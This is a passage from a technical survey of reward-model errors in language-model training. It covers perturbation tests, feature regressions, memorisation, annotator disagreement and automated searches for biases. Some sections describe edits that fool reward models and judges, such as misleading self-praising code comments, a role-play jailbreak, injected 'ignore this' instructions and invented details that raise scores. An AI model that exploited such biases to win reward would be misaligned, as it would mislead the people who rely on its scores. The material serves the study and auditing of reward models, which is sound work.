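| Attribute | Wrongly choosing the answer with the attribute | Wrongly rejecting it | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −26.3 | +3.6 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −21.4 | +4.4 | −17.0 |
| Length | −9.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | −2.1 | +5.9 | +3.8 |
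| Structure | −2.7 | +7.4 | +4.7 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The repair worked where the reward models had been choosing answers with the attribute far more often than people did. It seems to have overcorrected on structure and sycophancy, where skew was already at or below the human level. Every synthetic pair put the attribute on the worse answer, so the training could only reduce the models' preference for it. An auditor would need to know how often people choose the attribute before deciding whether to train against it.

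### Edits that should change nothing

These tests cover attributes that the researchers already suspected. Others have used similar edits to test hedging and the position of an answer, and some searches let software choose the attribute. Another approach is to make edits that shouldn't affect the ranking and check whether the ranking changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such edits to RewardBench and tested seven reward models that output a score and three language models that choose between answers. Most of the edits alter both answers in the same way. The table gives the average fall in accuracy for some of the edits.

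| Edit | Average fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Add the comment "bad" to each line of the right program and "good" to each line of the wrong one | 59 |
| Append the wrong program to the right one, and the reverse, where the added code never runs | 48 |
| Replace letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets | 29 |
| Encode the prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher | 22–26 |
| Paste the right answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 17 |
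| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 12 |
| Swap the layout of the final result in maths answers | 11 |
| Substitute, insert or delete a character in 30% of words | 3–7 |
| Add the comment "bad" to each line of both programs | 2 |
| Add quotation marks, or a random Twitter handle or link | About 0 |

The five most harmful edits account for more than half of the sum of the average accuracy drops across all 28, while eight edits lower accuracy by about 2 points or less. The two most harmful apply only to Python problems, a small part of the benchmark.

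The size of a drop in accuracy also indicates its cause. If an edit only added random noise to the scores, accuracy would fall towards 50% but not below it. With the misleading comments, average accuracy on Python fell from 91% to 32%, so the models must be responding consistently to something in the edit. The version with "bad" in both programs shows that comments as such do little harm, but that an answer containing praise or criticism of itself gets a score to match. Accuracy also fell below 50% in some individual models. One role-play jailbreak cut a 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 91% to 8%, while another judge of the same size only fell from 92% to 89%.

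Paraphrasing is harder to interpret. It lowered one Skywork model's accuracy from 91% to 75%, which could be due to random noise or to the loss of a cue in the original answers. RewardBench has at least one such cue, because in every maths pair the right answer puts its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two layouts lowered the same model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since a language model wrote them without a strict check.

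A repair experiment gives some support to general fragility. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an added penalty,

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of the answer $y$. They trained only on paraphrases, but the model also became more stable under the other edits. For those, the average fall shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points on chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on reasoning, which includes the code and maths edits. If every edit had exposed a separate bias, training on paraphrases shouldn't have helped much with the rest. The smaller gain on reasoning suggests that the code edits do have causes of their own.

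The benefit was smaller than these figures suggest, because the repaired model was less accurate on the unedited benchmark. On the edited versions, its accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher on chat and reasoning and 2 points lower on safety.

### Removing the question

An edit can also remove something that ought to matter. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from maths problems and left only the worked solution. Their reward models are trained to predict whether a solution is correct, not which answer people prefer. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks when these models are used for best-of-N.

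| Reward model | No selection | Question present | Question removed | Question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores each step, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question lowered the Skywork models' scores by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but choosing among 16 solutions had raised them by only 2 to 3 points. Across the four models, 71–93% of the gain from selection remained without the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on whether they are coherent, not on whether they follow from the question.

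The last column suggests that the models do use the question, since a wrong question removed most or all of the benefit for three of the four models. Changing the numbers in the question also moved the scores more than deleting the question did. This is probably because a worked solution repeats most of the question's content, so a model loses little when the question is missing but can detect a mismatch when it is present. The experiment therefore shows that the models rely on coherence, but it does not identify a group of errors that would occur in normal use, where the question is always present.

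Chat reward models use the prompt when they score an answer. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each answer under its own prompt and under four random ones. In six reward models, a wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and the true prompt gave the highest score for 88–99% of answers, compared with 20% by chance. Rewording the prompt accounted for at most about 5% of the variance in scores. The losses under paraphrase in *reWordBench* therefore probably come mostly from rewording the answers, although even small shifts in score can reverse the ranking of two answers that score closely.

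### From a score change to an error

Editing an answer can prove that a reward model relies on an attribute, but not that the attribute causes many errors on ordinary answers. As with the style bonus in RM-Bench, a bonus for the attribute reverses a ranking only if it exceeds the better answer's content margin. The two answers in an edited pair have nearly the same content, so the margin is close to zero. A bonus of only 0.01 on every pair could therefore produce a skew of 100%. In a natural pair, the margin is usually larger, and the bonus can cause an error only if the worse answer has the attribute and the better one lacks it.

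For example, suppose that in 10% of natural pairs only the worse answer has the attribute, and that the bonus exceeds the margin in a fifth of those pairs. The attribute then causes errors in 2% of all pairs. If the reward model's overall error rate is 20%, the attribute accounts for only a tenth of its errors, even if the model gets every edited pair wrong. The misleading code comments are an extreme case. They cause more errors than any other edit in *reWordBench*, but real programs almost never contain them, so they account for almost no natural errors unless a policy learns to write them.

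The repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It greatly reduced the biases towards jargon and vagueness, but average RewardBench scores barely changed. If those biases had caused many of the errors on that benchmark, reducing them should have raised the scores, unless the repair introduced about as many new errors.

*DynaCF* (2026) uses a test closer to natural conditions. It takes a real preference pair, rewrites only the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone, and checks whether that answer now scores below the original rejected one. The two answers still differ in content, so a small bonus for style no longer decides every pair. If the reward model ranked the original pair correctly but the rewrite reverses the ranking, the model was right partly because of style. The error rate doesn't include such pairs, but they could become errors if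 the rejected answer had the favoured style instead.

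## How much of the error a list of features explains

Researchers can estimate how much of a reward model's error on ordinary, unedited answers can be attributed to features such as length. They describe every pair in a dataset with a long list of features and test how well the list predicts the reward model's performance. In the most direct test of this kind, by Verhoeven and colleagues, the features explained 52% of the variation in performance on one dataset and 38% on another.

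### Pairs inside and outside the training data

A reward model can rank a pair correctly because it learned a general rule or because that pair was in its training data. To separate the two, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models per dataset, each on a different random subset. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other 5. Whole users went in or out together, so no model had trained on other choices by the people it was tested on. For each pair, three numbers follow:

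$$\text{TM} = \text{average of } \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big) \text{ over the 20 models trained on the pair},$$

$$\text{TG} = \text{the same average over the 5 models not trained on it}, \qquad \text{CM} = \text{TM} - \text{TG}.$$

Counterfactual memorisation (CM) is the improvement on a pair that comes from training on that pair. TG matters most for understanding errors, because a reward model in use scores answers that were not in its training data.

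One dataset was PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the highest-rated model wrote all the later answers. The other dataset was the English part of Community Alignment, in which users in India and the United States picked the best of four answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four, with instructions to express diverse values. PRISM yielded about 58,000 pairs and Community Alignment about 137,000.

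The reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data to study memorisation. The models then ranked 63% of held-out pairs correctly on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment, down from peaks of 65% and 72% after one pass.

### Predicting performance from features

Verhoeven and colleagues used classifiers and language models to measure 84 features of every answer. The features cover length and complexity, emotion, politeness, flattery, conversational acts such as apologising, and behaviours such as complying or refusing. For each feature, a pair's value is the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's. They also used the datasets' own records of who the user was, which model wrote each answer, and the user margin, which is how much higher the user rated the preferred answer. Community Alignment has no ratings,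 so they estimated its margin from prompts that several users had judged. A small neural network then predicted TM, TG and CM for pairs it had not trained on.

| Share of variance explained ($R^2$) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on pairs in the training data (TM) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Performance on held-out pairs (TG) | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Memorisation (CM) | 0.39 | 0.33 |

These figures concern the average probability that the models gave to the preferred answer, not the coarser right-or-wrong marks in the invented audit. If the probabilities followed a bell curve, an $R^2$ of 0.52 would correspond to an $R^2$ of about 0.32 for the marks. The 30% of PRISM pairs with the lowest predicted probabilities would then contain about 60% of the errors. The errors would be nearly as concentrated as in the audit, where the slice of long answers held 67.5% of the errors in 30%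 of the pairs. But picking out these PRISM pairs takes the whole list of features, while a single phrase picked out the audit's slice.

Each feature compares the preferred answer with the rejected one, so the network's inputs contain information about which answer the person chose. If a reward model scored answers purely by length, the difference in length would predict its performance on every pair almost perfectly, however often the model agreed with people. A high $R^2$ therefore means that the reward model's preferences are easy to describe, and its errors are the pairs where those preferences favour the rejected answer. An auditor with labelled pairs can use such a description, but it is less useful to a developer monitoring reinforcement learning, where the answers have no labels.

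Verhoeven and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which features mattered. This method from game theory divides each prediction among the features according to how much adding each one changes it, averaged over the orders in which they could be added. They also measured how well each group of features predicts performance by itself. The table shows both results for held-out pairs.

| Group of features | PRISM: average contribution | PRISM: $R^2$ alone | Community Alignment: average contribution | Community Alignment: $R^2$ alone |
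|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.44 | 0.12 | (one model) | (one model) |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Complying, refusing and similar behaviours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Conversational acts | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| User margin | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Who the user was | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
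| Flattery | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The two measures give very different results. On PRISM, length and complexity made the second-largest contribution to the predictions but predicted nothing alone. The user's identity showed a similar pattern on Community Alignment. A feature can be predictive only in combination with others, but a gap this wide is a reason to trust the totals in the previous table more than any ranking of individual features.

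Some of the strongest predictors are not properties of the answers. A developer can't determine the user margin from two new answers, and so can't collect more pairs where the user had a strong preference without asking users first. The identity of the model that produced each answer is closer to a description of style, but it is also of limited use, because in best-of-N or reinforcement learning all the competing answers come from the same policy. Community Alignment is more like that situation, so its 0.38 is probably the better guide, and the answers' own features account for only part of that figure.

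### What the reward models memorised

The pairs with high memorisation scores suggest why some of the errors occur. Verhoeven and colleagues describe three patterns.

When users preferred one response by a large margin, the models did much better on training pairs but hardly any better on held-out pairs. An ideal reward model would handle such pairs with general rules and reserve memorisation for close calls. The training loss partly explains this pattern on PRISM, because it required a wider score gap for pairs with a larger user margin. But the margin was also the strongest predictor of memorisation on Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

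Accidents of data collection also strongly predicted errors. On PRISM, the reward models preferred the typical output of certain language models, and they did much worse on held-out pairs where the user had rejected an answer from a language model that was usually popular. On Community Alignment, they did especially badly on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics. They conclude that the models memorised a trait of this group. But noisier labels from the second round would produce the same pattern, because memorising random choices doesn't help a model predict new ones.

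The last pattern comes from simple rules that usually work. On held-out pairs, the models' scores depended heavily on length and on whether an answer complied with the request. The models learned the exceptions, such as a preferred answer that was short or a refusal, mostly by memorising them. On exceptions they had not memorised, they favoured the longer or more compliant answer. This is the same attribute bias that the controlled edits revealed, but in unedited pairs. Flattery contributed little overall, although the models did worse on held-out pairs where only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing of a question.

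### Whether the unexplained part is scattered

It is tempting to read the unexplained 48% and 62% as scattered error. Several other things could produce the same remainder.

The most obvious possible source of the unexplained error is a missing feature. None of the 84 features measures whether an answer is correct, and few measure how well it fits its prompt. Factual accuracy and following precise instructions were among the weakest areas on *RewardBench 2*, so the list omits some of the areas where errors are known to be concentrated. A larger network or more accurate measurements of the same features might also explain more of the error.

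The average over five held-out models also contains noise that no feature could predict. The less closely the models agree, the more this noise lowers the Community Alignment figure of 0.38. If the probabilities from any two models had a correlation of 0.7, removing the noise would raise the figure only to 0.41. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure would rise to 0.56. The smaller correction seems more likely, since the models share a starting point and most of their training data.

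Wrong labels in the held-out pairs need not lower $R^2$ much, although they look like scattered errors in an ordinary audit. A wrong label swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which reverses the features along with the probability, so the network can predict the result about as well as before. But some of the "errors" that the features explain well will be pairs where the reward model was right. Noise in the training labels could still lower $R^2$ by making the 25 models differ more from one another.

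The findings may also depend on model size. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model, training on fewer subsets. The pair-by-pair results correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features ranked highest. Many reward models in use are several times larger. If they no longer rely on the simplest rules, a list of surface features should explain less of their behaviour.

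The unexplained share is best treated as an upper limit on how much of the variation is scattered, at least for reward models like these. The explained share is a lower limit on how much some description could capture, but it includes the user margin and the user's identity, neither of which describes a kind of answer.

### Features that predict the labels

Researchers who choose the features in advance can only find what they thought to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find the features instead. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns a dictionary of entries and rebuilds each difference from only a few of them, so each entry tends to stand for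 one recognisable thing. Their dictionaries had 32 entries, with about four active for any pair.

GPT-5 wrote a short description of each feature based on five pairs where the feature was strongly active. A second language model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept it only if the results matched the feature's activity. They then used a plain regression on the 32 features to predict which answer people had preferred. The table compares the AUC of this regression with those of a regression on the full embeddings and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. AUC is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions.

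| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over chance that the features recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67% across the five datasets, of the seven they studied, for which Movva and colleagues give figures. On LMArena, a few dozen phrases predict which answer wins nearly as well as a trained reward model does. Two of the strongest describe Markdown formatting, which raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusals, which lowered it by 31.

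This result explains people's labels, not the reward model's errors. The third of the gain that the features miss comes from pairs where the reward model predicts people's choices better than the list does, so it reflects the reward model's successes. Its errors show up as the gap between its AUC and 1, which the regression doesn't cover. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and code, where reward models often do badly.

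The features can still suggest where errors will appear. On Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely cause. In the examples that Movva and colleagues print, sustainability was irrelevant to the question. One user, for instance, asked what to wear to a formal event and got advice to rent or buy second-hand. A reward model trained on these labels could learn a general penalty for mentioning sustainability and apply it even when a user asks about the subject. Tests on similar data would not reveal the problem, because the penalty matches the annotators' preferences there.

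Short descriptions generally work well, but HH-RLHF is an exception. Even the full embedding recovers only about half of the reward model's gain there, so much of the signal is lost before the autoencoder is applied. Adding terms for how the prompt and answer relate raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which closed a fifth of the gap. Lengthening the list from 32 to 128 features of the same kind did not improve predictions on average across the seven datasets, because many of the new features repeated the old ones.

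Verhoeven and colleagues tried a version of the method on their own pairs. On PRISM, it linked the most heavily memorised pairs to very brief preferred answers, some of a single word, which fits the bias towards length. Pairs with middling scores often involved political topics on which users might reasonably prefer different answers. Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues reported, and many entries in their list had nearly identical descriptions. Movva and colleagues, however, found similar features on HH-RLHF when they changed the random seed or the embedding model.

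### How predictable people are

When a reward model and a person disagree, the person's choice may be the irregular one. PRISM offers a way to check this because its participants rated several answers to the same prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings. Together, the model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding twelve features of the text, such as length, lists, relevance to the prompt and refusal language, raised this to 25.6%. Length had the strongest effect of the twelve, adding 5.6 rating points for each standard deviation.

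A quarter is much less than the 52% that features explained for reward models on the same dataset. The two numbers measure different things with different features, so the exact gap means little. But the difference is consistent with reward models following fairly regular rules and people departing from them for reasons that are hard to describe.

When Chen and colleagues turned their ratings formula into a predictor of choices, it ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, and a more flexible method added 1.1 points. The reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues reached 63–65% on PRISM, though on a broader set of pairs that included later turns. In those later turns, where the same model had written both answers, the formula's weights from the opening turn predicted the preferred answer 54.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A list of surface features therefore barely predicts what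 people want in the comparison closest to best-of-N.

Personal taste may explain some of the error that the listed features do not. Chen and colleagues found that participants differed in stable ways, especially in how much they valued length. Yet the best use of personal information improved accuracy by just 0.13 points. Most participants had only about six conversations, and weights estimated separately from each half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of just 0.02. Errors caused by a user's consistent preference for short answers will therefore look scattered to an auditor. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *PRISM-X*, which tested policies instead of predictors. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and found that people liked a model tuned to their own past ratings only slightly more than one tuned to everyone's.

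### Disagreement as a ceiling

If people disagree about a pair, no reward model can match all of them. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. The paper's model reached 65.7%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

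That bound is too low. Suppose a share $q$ of experts prefers answer A. Then

$$P(\text{two experts agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = \max(q,\,1-q).$$

If each expert independently picks A with probability $q = 0.8$, two experts agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a random expert 80% of the time. When experts agree 71.4% of the time, the maximum accuracy for predicting one expert's choice is between 71.4% and 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The maximum is higher if the target is the majority vote of three experts. Ambiguity could therefore account for anywhere from well under half to most of the model's errors.

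Small panels can mislead in the other direction. *TASTE* (2026) collected five votes on each pair of AI-generated graphic designs and used the average share of votes on the winning side, 0.741, as a human ceiling. Five people tossing coins would average 0.69 on that measure, because the larger side always has at least three votes. *TASTE* also proposes reporting accuracy separately for lopsided and closely split votes, which is more useful. Errors on pairs with a 5–0 or 4–1 vote are likely to be real mistakes, so an auditor looking for clusters could start there. Errors on 3–2 pairs may have no explanation because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues, some annotators answer when they have no underlying preference.

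Experts also disagree more on some subjects than on others. Among the research reports, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. A reward model that was equally good at both would appear to have a cluster of errors in the arts.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), an earlier regression study, found signs of the same problem in HH-RLHF. The reward model it examined disagreed with the human label on 26% of the model's own training pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. So on many of the persistent errors, two separately trained models disagree with the annotator. Some of those labels are probably wrong,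 but the two models could also share a bias.

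## Open-ended searches for unknown biases

Controlled edits and regressions mostly test attributes that a researcher thought to list. The sparse autoencoders in the previous section needed no list, but they were used to describe people's choices rather than the reward model's errors. In an open-ended search, researchers use a language model to generate hypotheses about what a reward model wrongly rewards, then test each one on the reward model. These searches have repeatedly found biases that nobody had listed. It is harder to tell whether those biases are separate clusters of errors or just labels for scattered ones.

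### How a search works

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led *RewardBench 2* at the time. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it to an answer raises the reward model's score on average, but a judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. The judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search ran separately on 20 topics:

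1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model sees several answers to one prompt with their scores and lists features that are commoner in the high-scoring ones. It doesn't know that the task concerns reward models, because it might then recite biases it had read about. The scores it sees are also reversed, so that it looks for flaws.
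3. Another language model adds each listed attribute to existing answers with as small an edit as possible. The reward model and the judge compare the versions.
4. The search keeps the attributes that best combine a large rise in score with a low preference rate from the judge. A language model proposes four variations on each, and these go back to step 3. Five rounds test 320 attributes per topic.
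5. The survivors face new prompts, with edits by three language models from different companies. A person then removes duplicates and anything that isn't clearly undesirable.

To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compared the edited answer with the untouched original. Reber and colleagues had shown that this is risky because a rewrite can change other things too. Using three editors helps reduce this risk. One candidate bias, long bullet points in TikTok ideas, raised the score by 6.4 points with one editor but by 0.3 with another, and it failed the final test.

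### What the search found

The search produced 17 candidates in seven of the 20 topics. Ten of the candidates had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts. The table averages the results over the three editors. Its last column gives the share of the original answers that already had the attribute.

| Topic | Added attribute | Change in score | Judge prefers it | Already present |
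|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official | +1.2 | 13% | 1.6% |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | +1.7 | 34% | 5.5% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.8 | 12% | 10.2% |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective "as an AI" | +1.3 | 39% | 0.4% |
| Political opinions | Three spaces between words | +1.2 | 2% | 0.0% |
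| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.6 | 22% | 33.1% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.8 | 21% | 6.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | +1.2 | 33% | 16.5% |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +1.5 | 20% | 0.0% |
| Unethical requests | Mistakes that get people caught | +1.2 | 34% | 5.5% |

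Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1.2 means a predicted 77% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, so these effects are not tiny. The triple spaces are the clearest case of bias, because they leave the words unchanged and no reader would want them.

The quotations led Wang and colleagues to write a broader attribute by hand, which asked for specific invented details about the fictitious event that are "not overtly wrong". Adding these details raised the score by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time.

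All ten biases come from five topics on which language models often refuse, hedge or correct the user. In many of the printed examples, the original answer is a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and the edit adds a sentence to it. Several rows of the table may therefore describe a single bias against curt refusals. Adding an equally long but pointless sentence to the same refusals would test this.

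The judge also determines what counts as an error here, and judges have biases too, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. The search discards any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, however bad it is. It can also report a defensible preference as a bias. For example, the largest effect in the table is for suggesting professional help to a distressed person, and some people would share the reward model's preference.

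### A bias that changes sign

Wang and colleagues then tested the triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.4 on conspiracy theories to −3.7 on workplace emails. It was clearly positive on eleven topics and clearly negative on seven, and averaged +0.07. An auditor who pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

Adding a list similarly raised the score by 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides but by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. The earlier distinction between topic clusters and attribute biases is too simple for such cases, because identifying the errors requires both a topic and an attribute. There are far more of these combinations than topics or attributes, so a search could keep finding them for a long time, each covering very few pairs.

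### What a search misses

To measure how much their search overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted known biases. They made an ordinary reward model add a bonus for one of three attributes: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or lists. A second copy, with a penalty instead of a bonus, served as the judge. They added random noise to both and checked whether the guessing step named the planted attribute.

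The guesser could name the attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The share of sampled answers with the attribute mattered more, and detection was best when some answers had it and others didn't, though there were only ten trials per setting. The success under heavy noise is less reassuring than it seems, because a guesser that names an attribute the scores barely reflect is probably listing visible differences between the answers, and any language model would mention lists and headers. The test suggests that the search is unlikely to have missed obvious, widespread biases, but it provides little evidence about unusual ones.

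The triple spaces show how much luck is involved in finding unknown biases. Wang and colleagues found none in the original answers they checked. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the search tested spelling errors, which the reward model penalized. It then tested repeated words, which the model penalized more, followed by extra spacing and finally triple spaces. A search that tested only its first guesses would probably have missed them. When Wang and colleagues compared search designs with the same budget of 320 attributes, five rounds of variation did best, followed by three rounds and then a flat search with no feedback. But they ran each design only once, and only six topics produced any results.

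A search can also come close to a bias without describing it correctly. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested hypothesis-finding systems in simulated worlds where the true relationships were known. Its own system beat the alternatives, but in most of the cases it missed, a relevant variable had already come up in its search. The same problem occurred in a real search with the invented quotations. The search found a narrow version of the bias, and people had to notice the broader one, whose effect was twice as large.

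Repeating a search would give a rough idea of how many biases remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Similarly, if two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ biases, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2/m$. If each search finds ten biases, the estimate is 20 when they share five and 100 when they share only one. The true number is probably higher, because both searches will find the biases that are easy for a language model to guess.

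### Starting from the reward model's own errors

Wang and colleagues edited answers regardless of whether the reward model had ranked them correctly. A search that starts from ranking errors bears more directly on how those errors are distributed. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain, in short phrases, why a reward model scored one of two answers higher. They then tested each explanation in two ways. Adding the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. They trained the explainer on the explanations that passed both tests.

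Even after this training, only 38–48% of explanations passed both tests on new pairs, although any change in the right direction counted as a pass. The explanations nearly always sounded sensible, so a pattern that someone infers from reading a handful of errors may be wrong even if it seems plausible.

To look for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He, Wu and colleagues explained its scores on 50 pairs. They kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human choice and the explanation had passed both tests. GPT-5.5 merged what was left into six candidate mechanisms:

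- padding that repeats the same content
- more formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details back
- adding neighbouring topics that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Six features are a lot to name from so few errors, about 15 if the reward model got 30% of the pairs wrong. Four of the six also make an answer longer, so they may overlap. Assertive wording is nearly the opposite of stated uncertainty, so one or the other can explain an error whether the worse answer sounded more confident or less.

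Fine-tuning gives a better test of whether the mechanisms' names are meaningful. For each mechanism, GPT-4o added the named behaviour to the rejected answers in existing preference pairs. After filtering, 528 to 811 of these pairs remained per reward model, and He, Wu and colleagues mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs. They fine-tuned a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of known biases.

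| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Targeted pairs always did better than ordinary ones, by 3 to 5 points for the two weaker models and by less than half a point for the strongest. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60–71% of the improvement. Targeted pairs also had no advantage in that benchmark's style category for any model, even though several of the six mechanisms concern style. For RM-Mistral-7B, the extra gains were in flawed reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers. The targeted training evidently taught the models something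 useful, but it is unclear whether what they learned corresponds to the named mechanisms.

### Failures without names

A search can also look directly for misranked answers and name the biases later. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the reward model's own scores to steer how an answer was written. To find good answers with unfairly low scores, they started with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step they considered its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and favoured those that lowered the score, with a term to keep the text fluent. The result counted as a reward model failure if it scored below the original bad answer. To find bad answers with high scores, they did the reverse, starting with a policy trained on swapped labels.

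On two safety datasets, this method found undervalued good answers more effectively than random changes or prompts based on listed attributes, but it had no such advantage for overvalued bad answers. Its success doesn't show how common errors are in ordinary use, because a procedure that pushes towards a low score at every word should find failures in almost any imperfect model.

Unnamed failures are not necessarily scattered, either. In the printed examples, a refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, while a fluent answer that helped scored +2.1. The refusal was full of misspellings and stray capitals, as were several other failures, so a reader could easily name that cluster. It's also debatable whether a low score for garbled text is a mistake.

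Pathmanathan and Huang then added corrected failures to the training data, enlarging it by about 10%, and retrained the reward model. On average, the model became more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling but slightly less robust to capitalisation. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, a drop of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512. So a developer can repair some failures without knowing what they have in common, although Pathmanathan and Huang say their method finds examples of failures without explaining why they occur.

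### Patterns in the data that a model may not use

Searching preference data alone can produce a much longer list. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for more than 300 words. They ran each check on half of the data, kept those significantly related to the label after correcting for multiple testing, and retested them on the other half. For ordinary text classifiers, they also edited the pattern out of the text to see whether the prediction changed.

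They applied the first two stages to *RewardBench 2* without testing any reward model, so the results describe shortcuts in the benchmark's answers, not the errors of any reward model. The table lists the number of patterns alongside the failure rates that *RewardBench 2* reports for the reward model Wang and colleagues searched.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Failure rate of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
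|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | 1.6% |
| Safety | 61 | 3.3% |
| Factuality | 3 | 15.4% |
| Maths | 4 | 22.4% |
| Precise instructions | 0 (of 95 candidates) | 33.7% |

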